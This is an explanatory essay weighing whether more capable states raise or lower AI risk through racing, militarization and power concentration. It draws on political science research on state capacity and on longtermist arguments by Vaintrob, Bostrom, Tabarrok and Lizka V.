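# Do More Capable States Increase AI Risk? Racing, Militarization and Power Concentration

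## What state capacity is and how it could affect AI risk

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its laws and its leaders' decisions. It includes the ability to tax, administer, gather information, enforce rules and fight. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some countries grow faster or have fewer civil wars than others. Some people who care about the long-term future think that making governments more competent is a safe goal, because competent governments will cope better with whatever dangers AI brings. Critics reply that the same competence can speed up an arms race, put AI into weapons and surveillance sooner, or help someone seize power.

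The general ability has four main parts. Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise revenue, for example by having employers withhold income tax from wages. Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) notes that no state before about 1850 could tax people's income at source without their consent or that of their neighbours or kin. Informational capacity is the ability to know who and what is in the territory, for example by registering births. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020) measured it for 85 states from 1789 onward by checking whether each had a reliable census, civil and population registers, a statistical agency and a regular statistical yearbook. Coercive capacity is the ability to enforce rules and defend borders, for example by sending bailiffs when a tenant ignores an eviction order.

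Administrative capacity is a state's ability to carry out its work through competent officials, and one way to test it is through the postal service. The economist Alberto Chong and colleagues sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries. About 60% came back, after 228 days on average. The political scientists Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, compared these results with their own index of state capacity. Among countries of similar income, those scoring one point higher (roughly one standard deviation) returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters, and returned them about 69 days sooner.

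Whether the parts of state capacity develop separately matters for AI, because a reformer might want good safety inspectors without also getting better weapons procurement. Hanson and Sigman used a statistical model to look for distinct extractive, coercive and administrative dimensions in 21 indicators covering 1960 to 2015, but did not find them. Only a model with a single dimension gave consistently stable results, and they concluded that real strength in one part probably requires at least some strength in the others. The number of police officers per thousand people had a correlation of only 0.03 with the overall index. Brambor and colleagues found more separation. Gains in informational capacity went with extensions of the vote but not with stronger political competition, and fiscal capacity had a different history. The two findings are compatible. Countries that are good at one thing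 tend to be good at the others, but this pattern across whole countries and several decades leaves open whether a government could build up one agency and leave the rest alone.

The most useful definition of state capacity for the question about AI is probably the one in *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2016). When a government adopts a policy, *p*, to bring about an outcome, *y*, its capacity is the strength of the causal link from *p* to *y*. A high-capacity government is therefore more likely to succeed than a low-capacity government that tries the same thing. Revenue, skilled staff and information strengthen the link. Lindvall and Teorell would multiply these resources rather than add them, because money does little for a state that knows nothing about its population. The definition puts almost no restriction on *y*, which can be a pension system or, in their phrase, "even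 something sinister".

### Reach and restraint

Much of the later work relies on Mann's distinction between infrastructural and despotic power. Infrastructural power is a state's ability to reach into society and implement decisions throughout its territory, which is close to what people now mean by state capacity. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with society. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, whose despotic power lets her shout "off with his head" and have it done if the victim is within reach. She needs infrastructural power to catch someone who has fled to the far end of the realm.

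Imperial Rome and modern Britain are opposites in Mann's classification of states. A Roman emperor's powers were in principle nearly unlimited, but the imperial state could not reach far into society without help from other powerful groups. A British government can tax almost anyone's wages and enforce its will anywhere in the country within the day, but voters can dismiss it and the law binds it. Mann's other cases suggest that a state need not give up one kind of power to gain the other, since medieval European kings had little of either, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had a great deal of both.

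He did not think the two were wholly unrelated, though. A state with more reach makes more binding rules, and so has more chances to act despotically towards individuals and weak minorities, even in a democracy. He also thought that the dictatorships probably paid for their despotism with some loss of reach, since neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. Over the long run infrastructural power has grown, while despotism has come and gone in every epoch. (The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the range in which state and society are both strong, and each restrains the other, the narrow corridor.)

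State capacity is distinct from democracy. Lindvall and Teorell define capacity as the state's influence on society, whereas democracy concerns society's influence on the state. Singapore had one of the 25 highest scores in Hanson and Sigman's index for 2015, which they take as a sign that the index isn't just measuring democracy. Somalia, Yemen and the Central African Republic were near the bottom. State capacity is also distinct from size. Population has little correlation with the index, and a government can do relatively few things and do them well, which is how the political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes the United States. Wealth is harder to separate from capacity. The correlation between the index and (log) income per head is 0.79, and countries with higher scores in 1960 were richer in 2010 even after adjusting for their income in 1960. A state that becomes more capable may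 well become richer too over decades.

### Why some longtermists favour broad improvements

Longtermists hold that the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions of years or more. He placed the ways to improve that path on a spectrum from targeted to broad. Targeted measures aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid. Broad measures, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. He mentioned improving the political system as one of the indirect ways to help, but said that no one knows where on the spectrum the best opportunities lie.

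One common argument for broad interventions is historical. *Broad vs. narrow interventions* collects several versions of it. This is a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In one version, the writer Gwern Branwen imagines someone in England in 1500 who wants to save humanity from destruction and so spends a lifetime studying the Devil, when scientific work or investment would have done some good. In another, the essayist Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have guessed which issues would be important centuries later, but might have guessed that peace and sound institutions would matter.

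The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these comparisons may mislead, because most existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century, and people can work on those technologies directly. Ord adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work. This reply seems strong for AI, since it is already clear in 2026 that AI will matter. But there is still a case for competent government, because many targeted measures, such as a legal duty to test new models, need a government that can enforce them.

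Better government also appeals because it applies to many dangers at once. *Improving decision making in key institutions*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists great-power conflict, AI, pandemics and climate change among the problems that better decisions would help with. 80,000 Hours also asks whether better emergency procedures would have brought rapid COVID tests to Americans sooner. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report*, written for donors, sets out six tasks for governments that face catastrophic risks: to foresee them, understand them, prevent them, prepare for them, respond to them and recover from them. Founders Pledge calculates that if the chance of extinction is just 0.1% a year, humanity has a less than 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. At that rate a one-off fix is not enough, so institutions that keep doing the six tasks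 look valuable. However, Founders Pledge concedes that the value of broad political reform is very hard to establish, and 80,000 Hours is unsure which reforms are best and whether large bureaucracies would adopt them.

Much of this work is about decision quality, meaning how well an institution's choices serve its own goals. A competent government in the everyday sense has both decision quality and capacity, which means it chooses actions that suit its goals and carries them out. A government can have both whatever its goals are. Moss, Clayton and Green, who set out in 2021 to organise the field, therefore included both technical quality and agreement with the values of effective altruism in their definition of better institutional decision-making. The second is a version of value alignment, which here means how far an institution's goals agree with general welfare, not the alignment of an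 AI system. A reform can greatly improve technical quality without changing value alignment.

People who call better government a "robust" bet usually mean that it does well across many possible futures. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, uses a stricter sense, in which an intervention is robust to the extent that the argument for its doing more good than harm does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, including ways it might backfire that nobody has thought of. (Philosophers call having no adequate grounds at all for judging the total long-run effects "cluelessness".) He distinguishes two parts of robustness. Outcome robustness means that it would be good to move the target, here state capacity, in the intended direction. Implementation robustness means that the particular reform does move it that way and does not disturb something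 else enough to cancel the gain, say by freeing a president from judicial checks.

The objection to strengthening states is mainly about outcome robustness, or whether a stronger state is desirable even if the reform works. State capacity is useful for many problems, but that does not settle the question, since a capable tax office can help a state prepare for pandemics and also pay for an arms race.

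### How states bear on AI risk

Four outcomes are at stake. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. The second is a war between major powers that AI helps to cause or makes far more destructive. The third is catastrophic misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to do mass harm, for instance with an engineered pathogen. The fourth is lasting tyranny, in which AI helps to make a regime permanent. Estimates of these dangers vary widely. Founders Pledge cites Ord's figure of a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the coming century, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel's range of 0.1% to 1% for AI.

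In late 2026, companies rather than governments build the most capable AI systems, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the lead. Chinese companies are some months behind, and several publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Governments mostly act on these companies from outside. They can require tests before a release, demand documents, restrict exports of advanced chips, approve or refuse data centres, and buy AI for their armies and police. In an emergency, a government might try to take over a laboratory. All of this takes state capacity. A testing law, for example, has little effect without officials who understand the tests. A strong state can enforce its rules on data centres in its territory, but even a strong state would struggle to recall copies of a model once they have spread.

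The objection is that state capacity could increase AI risk through racing, militarization and power concentration. A technology race is a contest to develop a technology first, in which each side can gain speed by giving up safety. A state that can raise money, get power stations built and recruit engineers quickly can compete harder in such a race. Militarization is the spread of AI into weapons, command and military planning, and the direction of AI development towards those uses. The worry is that a defence ministry that is good at buying and installing software will adopt military AI sooner. Power concentration occurs when one person or a small group gains largely unchecked power. A state with good records on every citizen and agencies that reliably carry out orders gives more power to whoever captures it, and AI could do work for which a coup once needed many human supporters.

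The question is whether total AI risk rises or falls if a state becomes more competent and nothing else changes. Total risk covers all four outcomes, weighted by how likely and how bad they are. We need the total because greater capacity may lower some risks and raise others. A police force with better data, for example, might stop more would-be terrorists but also watch more dissidents, which would reduce the risk of misuse and increase the risk of tyranny. Because capacity strengthens the link between a government's policies and their outcomes, whatever those policies are, the answer depends on what the government would try to do about AI and which of those efforts would gain most from better execution.

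"Nothing else changes" means that the state keeps the same goals and the same checks on its rulers, and that the rest of the world starts from the same position. Other countries may then react. If a rival government notices the improvement, becomes alarmed and speeds up its own AI programme, the added danger counts as an effect of the improvement.

The effect on AI risk also depends on which states become more capable. If only one does, it gains on its rivals, which may speed up, give up or seek an agreement. If all states improve together, their relative positions may not change, but each can develop AI faster and check more reliably whether the others are keeping a treaty. The effect on risk need not be the same in both cases. Greater capacity in the United States or China directly affects the race to build frontier AI. In a country with no frontier AI company, it has little effect on that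 race, but it still affects how well the police can stop a bioterrorist or monitor the political opposition.

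## The case that capable states lower AI risk

AI companies know more about their models than any government does, and a group of them could probably agree on sensible safety standards. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that such standards might be better than anything officials could write. But an industry group has no legal power to make a company follow them, and with many billions of dollars at stake, some company may well refuse. Even the best-known proposals for private regulation of AI rely on a government office to supervise the private regulators and shut out the bad ones. People who want to strengthen governments add that the United States is short of the competence this supervision requires and may be losing more of it.

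### A government that falls behind AI

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, makes this argument about the US federal government. It covers one part of state capacity, the government's use of AI in its own work. With better AI, the agency that sets technical standards could test new models rapidly, and the office that controls exports could monitor automatically for breaches.

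Vaintrob's evidence that the government lags in adopting AI comes mainly from job advertisements and surveys. Private employers' advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the difference was growing. Public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because agencies lack technical staff, buy software slowly, run old computer systems and give officials little reward for trying something new. Even if the government always stayed two years behind, the gap in ability would grow if AI improved more each year than the year before. Vaintrob allows that a plateau in AI progress, or a decision to make adoption a top national priority, could keep the gap from widening.

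Adoption has since sped up. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Some of the growth probably reflects clearer reporting rules, and nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were at or before the pilot stage. Staffing looks worse, as agencies had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise since the start of 2025. These figures do not show whether the gap has closed, since private firms have been adopting AI quickly too. Agencies also seem to be getting better at deploying AI faster than they are getting better at checking it, since Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about precautions such as testing, monitoring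 and appeals.

One of Vaintrob's three reasons for wanting faster adoption anyway is that AI may create dangers faster than officials can understand them. If the government cannot pass and enforce sensible laws, AI companies will have to regulate themselves, and somebody is more likely to release a model that nobody can control. A government that cannot keep up may also fail to secure the international agreements that could prevent a large war. Agencies need time to train staff, vet new hires and update sensitive systems, so they cannot wait until the danger arrives to start.

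State capacity also helps keep democratic oversight relevant. Firms that use AI well could gain a great deal of money and political influence, partly through AI-assisted lobbying. A government without its own experts has to trust the companies that sell it AI, which are often the ones it is supposed to regulate. Power could also shift within the government without anyone planning it. If one department adopts AI while most others do not, it can handle more work and gradually take on more responsibility. The Department of Defense already had 70–90% of federal AI contracts. A legislature or inspectorate that cannot follow what is going on is easier to bypass, which tempers the fear that capable states concentrate power.

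Finally, slow adoption now could lead to reckless adoption later. After a conspicuous failure or a change of priorities, agencies might rush to install AI everywhere with little testing. By then the systems would probably be more powerful and the market more concentrated, so mistakes would do more harm and the government would have less bargaining power. Gradual adoption gives officials a chance to make small mistakes first.

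If the federal government's adoption of AI never picks up, Vaintrob fears "state capacity collapse", in which the government becomes largely ineffective and vulnerable. Vaintrob considers this worryingly probable but gives no numerical estimate. Many existing plans for reducing AI risk would then be useless, because they assume that the federal government can carry them out. Independent auditors, other governments and the companies themselves would have to do what they could. A government that stands still while companies improve loses power relative to them, so a stronger government should be compared with that outcome rather than with the present balance.

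Vaintrob concedes that government adoption of AI carries several risks. Foreign governments might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own, which could start an increasingly reckless race. Government demand would probably also attract more investment into AI, leaving less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems. Automated military processes might escalate a conflict, and people who control the government's AI might use it to subvert democracy. Vaintrob does not try to weigh these dangers as a whole against the benefits. She rejects the choice between speeding up and slowing down as too simple, because no single measure controls adoption, and recommends judging each measure separately. That is sensible advice for an official, but it leaves open whether making the state more competent in general would be good.

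### Building capacity before anyone is sure

Winter and Bullock think governments should not put off building the ability to write and enforce strict rules for AI, even though uncertainty about the technology is a good reason to wait before writing them. They assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could arrive within ten years. They also assume that nobody yet knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, and that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight. Their argument depends most on their last assumption, that competent institutions take years to build.

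A government that wants to oversee advanced AI has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share the results, and create legal powers that can adapt as the technology changes. If it starts only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably finish too late. Even the early steps can be slow. In 2024, Germany joined a declaration in Seoul that supported the development of AI safety institutes. About two years later, on 8 June 2026, its National Security Council formally decided to establish one, according to LawAI, the legal research institute where Winter and Bullock work.

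Rules written too early can go out of date. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly irrelevant. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but its cost threshold would soon have been outdated. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Winter and Bullock would rather have a competent agency revise such definitions than have a legislature pass a new law each time.

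The "radical" part of their proposal is that governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on this preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to advanced AI would justify a measure many times over. A measure with a chance *p* of producing a benefit *B* is worth its cost *c* if *pB* > *c*. When *B* is enormous, almost any affordable measure meets this condition.

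But this leaves out the possibility that a measure does harm. If it has a chance *q* of causing a harm *H*, the condition becomes *pB* − *qH* > *c*. The harm could be as large as the benefit, since the dangers include war and lasting tyranny. If it is, *c* hardly matters, and the answer depends on whether the measure is more likely to help or to hurt. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, and their case depends on choosing measures for which *q* is very small.

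They choose reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better hiring and better security against theft. They deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They were writing during a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company over a contract negotiation. They admit that a president might need such powers in a real emergency. Safety testing seems much safer to them because it is hard to think of likely situations in which being very good at it would help a tyrant. This is plausible, though a team that can measure how well models break into computers will also know which model is best at it. The argument strongly supports a few specific abilities, but gives much weaker support to making states more capable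 in general.

### Technologies that only strong states could survive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more drastic argument for strong states in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and no one can uninvent it. Nuclear weapons might have been one, but they turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough, any determined student could have blown up a city, and a government would have struggled to keep the method secret or confiscate the materials.

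Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

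Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group and cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000 people. Bostrom estimates that even if persuasion halved their number, the risk from mass-destruction technologies of this kind might fall by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would require one attacker or thousands. Halving the group makes a difference only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, a range of about 0.3 powers of ten. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six powers of ten, the chance that it falls in that range is about 5–10%.

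The remaining option is to catch people before they act. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones whose recordings AI would monitor for suspicious activity. If this cost about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would take less than 1% of world output. He makes the same point about timing as Winter and Bullock: such a system would take many years to build, but the warning before a catastrophe might be only hours or days. A government could build it early and leave most of it switched off, though any future tyrant would then have it ready to use.

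For AI, the argument applies most directly to misuse. If a freely available model could help almost anyone make a pandemic virus, the world would be close to the one Bostrom imagined, where nuclear bombs are easy to make. A country with weak police would then endanger everyone, however well governed it was otherwise.

Preventing some accidents takes technical expertise rather than better policing. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misunderstood how one of the ingredients would behave. If developers made a comparable mistake about an AI system that everyone believed to be safe, the state would need people able to find the mistake.

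Stronger domestic control may make conflict between states worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. When a new weapon gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, even states with perfect control at home have a reason to strike. Bostrom sees a similar problem in a race to build superintelligent AI, where the leading developer might have to either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. These problems call for effective global governance. Better surveillance might help by making arms treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom thinks it at least as plausible that stronger domestic control would, on balance, make the problems worse. His argument therefore supports stronger policing against misuse, but not the claim that stronger states would race less.

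Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He offers one reason for much stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against others, and does not say that the world should build the surveillance system. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might permanently prevent political progress.

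### Faster invention as an alternative

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied to Bostrom that rapid technological progress in free societies protects people better than powerful government does. He argues that one technology can cancel out the danger from another. Cheap vaccines, better masks and stronger immune systems, for example, would all weaken the threat from engineered viruses without universal surveillance. If the urn holds one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote, people who draw one ball at a time have an even chance of drawing the black one first, while people who draw both together are safe. Tabarrok concludes that having more people invent more things at once reduces risk. Speed also helps if civilization can survive for a while after drawing a black ball, because the antidote will arrive sooner.

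One problem with this model is that an antidote has to be used as well as invented. One person can release a virus once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. The number of black balls that have antidotes also matters. Tabarrok thinks nearly all do, because technology is so powerful and varied. But a black ball in Bostrom's strict sense causes disaster by default, so this amounts to a claim that such technologies are rare or do not exist.

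Faster invention also means more chances for something to go wrong. Tabarrok supposes that every invention carries the same small risk to humanity's survival, set so that humanity had roughly even odds of surviving the billion or so inventions made so far. Each batch of 100,000 inventions is then 99.993% safe. But if people in 2200 made three billion inventions a year, they would have about a 12% chance of surviving the year. Antidotes would improve the odds, but only if they spread quickly.

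Tabarrok's doubts about governments are harder to answer. A state that can prevent a disaster may not try. Many governments could tax carbon emissions, yet most of them subsidise cars and fossil fuels, and almost all subsidise farming in ways that harm the environment. They do so to please well-organised interest groups, and voters barely notice the cost. Tabarrok sees no reason why a world government would behave better. It would need to suppress dissent to survive, and it would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, so it might develop the technologies it was supposed to prevent.

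Governments sometimes use their powers well. The Montreal Protocol, an international agreement to limit chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, reversed the damage. Bostrom also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. Tabarrok accepts that modest policing of the most dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could be worthwhile. They disagree more about general surveillance powers. Someone who expects the period of danger to end might accept such powers temporarily, but Tabarrok objects that nobody has a reliable way to take them back. Tabarrok seems right about this, and Bostrom's safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the surveillance system, are still only ideas.

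### Whether competent states notice their failures

A competent government might still deserve some trust if it was good at noticing and correcting its mistakes. It has better records and more skilled officials, so it should find out sooner when an AI system goes wrong. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a preprint, suggests that the opposite may happen. The title refers to the ministers of imperial China, who could control what the emperor knew. In one story, the minister Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and prosecuted the officials who said it was a deer, after which nobody dared to contradict him. Niu thinks that AI systems that select documents and draft decisions could gain similar influence without any plot, because busy officials find it easier to approve a polished draft than to check it.

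Niu tested part of this idea on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The study compared each country's score on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which measures the quality of digital government services, with whether the AI Incident Database recorded any incident there the following year. The database is a public collection of AI failures based largely on media reports. The analysis used 80 observations, compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a steady trend across the years.

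Countries were less likely to have a recorded incident after their digital services improved. A rise of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 digital services index went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498). The result was significant only at the 10% level. With ten countries, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of roughly 1 point. A second model gave a result significant at the 5% level (coefficient −6.337, standard error 3.190), which implies that the same rise nearly halves the odds of a recorded incident. But that model included only the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others, with 48 observations in total.

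Niu also found almost no relation between digital services and the number of incidents per head (−0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu describes this as a test of how many incidents occur once there has been at least one, but that interpretation is doubtful because the test uses the same 80 observations as the first, including some with no incidents. Better education and skills were associated with later growth in the share of workers with AI skills (0.492, standard error 0.261), again significant only at the 10% level. Taken at face value, these results suggest that capable countries build more AI and have fewer visible failures.

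The data are limited for such a broad conclusion. The United Nations publishes its index only every two years, so the yearly figures contain less information than a true annual series would. The index measures online services, which are only one part of state capacity. The database also includes failures by private companies, which may have little to do with the quality of a government's online services. Niu calls the study a plausibility probe and does not claim to have found the effect of state capacity on safety.

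Even a much stronger correlation would not show whether capable states are safer, because the database records only incidents that become public. A country with no recorded incidents may have prevented them, dealt with them quietly or hidden them. Niu's study therefore does not show that state competence makes AI more dangerous. It does weaken one argument that capable states are safer, since a shortage of scandals in well-run countries is poor evidence that their governments catch AI failures early.

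Two older scandals show that harm can build up even when an administration looks competent. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically sent debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove the notices wrong, which many poor people could not easily do. In the Netherlands, rigid enforcement and weak safeguards led to systematic errors against families who received childcare benefits. Both countries scored very highly on the United Nations' measures of digital government. Niu chose these cases because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. But they show that an agency can collect money efficiently while handling complaints badly. Australia needed a Royal Commission, an inquiry from outside the agency, to uncover the full extent of the failure.

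## The case that competence amplifies harmful aims as well as good ones

The dual-use objection is that general gains in state competence serve harmful purposes as readily as good ones. A government could catch all its mistakes and still do great harm, because some harmful policies work exactly as intended. An office that learns to buy computers quickly can equip secret police as easily as food inspectors.

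*The California case for state capacity as an EA cause area*, an EA Forum essay by someone who had worked on government reform for a decade, argues that effective altruists have little hope of solving the problems they care about while governments work so badly. One environmental review for California's planned Delta water tunnels ran to over 20,000 pages, and planning costs for 2021 to 2024 exceeded $340 million. A reader replied that strengthening a state without aligning it with human values is just as bad as making AI more capable without aligning it. That probably goes too far, since people have centuries of experience in restraining governments through elections and courts.

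### Multiplying aims by competence

Lizka V (2021), in *Disentangling “improving institutional decision-making”*, separates two kinds of work that effective altruists had been calling by one name. Value-neutral work, such as research on forecasting methods that anyone can use, helps institutions decide better without trying to change their aims or choosing institutions for their aims. Value-oriented work either tries to improve an institution's aims, as in a campaign to make parliaments consider future generations, or helps only institutions whose aims are already good.

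Not everyone wanted values in the picture. In a survey about the definition that Moss, Clayton and Green proposed, 43 people commented on its wording, and a large majority disliked the reference to effective altruist values. Most worried about putting off outsiders, but several thought that reformers should serve an institution's own preferences. Making a government more competent and changing nothing else is value-neutral work, which Lizka V finds the harder kind to justify. The reason is a rough formula:

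benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

Better decisions increase the benefit from a well-meaning institution and the damage from a harmful one. An institution's effect depends partly on how much power it has and on its value alignment, which is negative if its aims conflict with general welfare.

Whether the total rises or falls can depend on how powerful each state is. In an example with invented numbers, state A has a value alignment of +0.6, state B has −0.3, and a new forecasting method raises decision quality by 0.2 in both. If both states have a power of 1, A's improvement adds 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B's subtracts 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the net change is +0.06. If B has three times A's power, its improvement subtracts 0.18 and the net change is −0.06. The gains and losses cancel when B has twice A's power. The simple average of the two alignments is +0.15 in all three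 cases, so the average has to be weighted by power to show whether better forecasting helps or harms overall.

It also has to give more weight to the institutions that improve most. With equal power, A and B would cancel out if B gained 0.2 in decision quality and A only 0.1. Lizka V doubts that well-meaning institutions will adopt new methods first, having seen efficient institutions that do great harm and kindly ones that are slow to change. Lizka V would instead assume that adoption is unrelated to values. This may be too pessimistic about tools that spread mainly among their makers' friends, but governments can copy any published method.

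Lizka V uses "decision quality" to cover both choosing well and carrying out the choice. *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and Shovelain, 2020) separates intelligence, meaning knowledge and reasoning, from power, meaning resources such as money, political influence and physical force. More intelligence can change an actor's plans. A well-meaning government that wants AI to advance as fast as possible might reconsider if it understood the dangers better, whereas a bigger budget would only help it carry out the same plan faster. MichaelA and Shovelain therefore consider it safer to increase intelligence than power, and safer still to increase benevolence.

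State capacity, in the sense of how reliably a government's policies produce the intended outcomes, is mostly a form of power, although good records and statistics are closer to intelligence. This weakens the broad case for capable states, because even if better-informed governments choose wiser AI policies, governments with more money and more obedient agencies may not.

MichaelA and Shovelain also think that intelligence is dangerous below some threshold of benevolence. For example, explaining emerging technologies to policymakers may be good if they want to benefit all countries and generations, but bad if they are somewhat nationalistic or short-sighted. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent briefing most of the world's governments. That seems too cautious, because even a very nationalistic government wants to keep engineered viruses away from its own people. MichaelA and Shovelain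 allow that the threshold depends on the subject, so a self-interested military might safely learn how to compare global problems, but not how to do advanced biology.

### What the formula leaves out

A single score for each state doesn't show how governments' aims vary from one issue to another. Nearly every government wants to stop terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen. No government wants to lose control of its AI systems, though some may accept a higher chance of it to get ahead of a rival. Aims differ much more over war, and a ruler's wish to stay in office forever conflicts directly with everyone else's interest in avoiding tyranny.

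Broad reforms can therefore have mixed effects inside one country. Suppose that a state's alignment is +0.5 on safety testing and −0.2 on military AI, with equal weight on each. If competence rises by 0.1 in both areas, the net change is +0.03. If it rises by 0.3 in the defence ministry but 0.1 in the testing agency, the net change is −0.01. These numbers are also invented, but uneven improvement is likely. According to Vaintrob's figures, the Department of Defense already had most federal AI contracts, so a general push to adopt AI might well help it most.

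The formula also adds up institutions separately, which leaves out how they affect each other. Two governments may both want AI to develop slowly and safely, yet both hurry because each fears that the other will get there first. Suppose both have an alignment of +0.5 and equal power, and the decision quality of each rises from 0.5 to 0.7. By the formula, their combined benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.7. But if we assume that competition is most dangerous when both are good at it, we might subtract a penalty for rivalry equal to the product of their decision qualities. The penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.49, so the total falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

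This penalty is made up too, and if it were about a fifth smaller, the improvement would do slightly more good than harm. Its real size depends on how rivals respond to each other, which researchers try to work out with formal models of technology races. Both sides in this example have good intentions, so good intentions alone don't guarantee that the improvement does more good than harm.

### Competence and survival

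Better decisions also help an institution outlast its competitors, which Lizka V treats as a separate way of affecting the future. If three companies sell meat substitutes and one uses a process that harms the environment, better management at the other two could drive that company out of business. Similarly, a government that makes better decisions is more likely to win an economic or military contest, and its culture and values may then spread. The winner of a contest over advanced AI might shape what happens for a very long time.

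Suppose a reform raises state A's chance of prevailing over state B from 50% to 60%. The value of that change is 0.1 × (*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>), where *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> are how well the future goes if A or B prevails. The result is positive only if A's victory would be better than B's, regardless of whether A is a good state by any other standard.

Suppose an observer is only 55% sure that A's victory would be better and thinks the stakes are equally large either way. The expected benefit of A's victory is then 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 of what is at stake, and the reform is worth 1% of it. Lizka V similarly notes that being only 55% sure that an intervention helps rather than harms cuts its expected value by a factor of ten, but that a tenth of something huge may still be a lot.

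A few overlooked considerations could easily turn 55% into 45%. State A's values may change before it wins. State B may copy the reform, and a government with fewer scruples can use a new method in more ways. The contest may also lead to a war or a careless rush to build AI, in which case it hardly matters who was ahead. Lizka V concludes that such effects are so hard to predict that a calculation could get the sign wrong, and suspects that the largest effects are also the least predictable. For example, it is fairly easy to tell which of two small companies does more good, but that company's survival will make little difference.

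Many people would say they are far more than 55% sure whether they would prefer the United States or China to lead in AI. That may be reasonable, given how differently the two countries treat political opposition. But this preference is between the countries as they are today. It is weaker evidence about the world after one of them has built far more powerful AI, because it doesn't settle who would control that AI or whether anyone could.

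### What governments want from AI

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that governments have bad incentives in the very areas that matter for AI. Most of the harm from an existential catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so politicians have little reason to prevent it. They have much stronger reasons to outdo rival governments and, as he also argued in reply to Bostrom, to please well-organised groups at home. He gives the example of public debt, which leaves people who cannot yet vote with costs and a risk of default.

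Tabarrok worries that AI will follow the precedent of nuclear technology. Governments regulated nuclear power so heavily that the industry stagnated, while they competed to build the most dangerous weapons in history. He expects governments to restrain private AI developers in a similar way while they keep building military, policing and propaganda systems for themselves. AI might advance more slowly overall, but its worst uses would advance faster relative to the rest.

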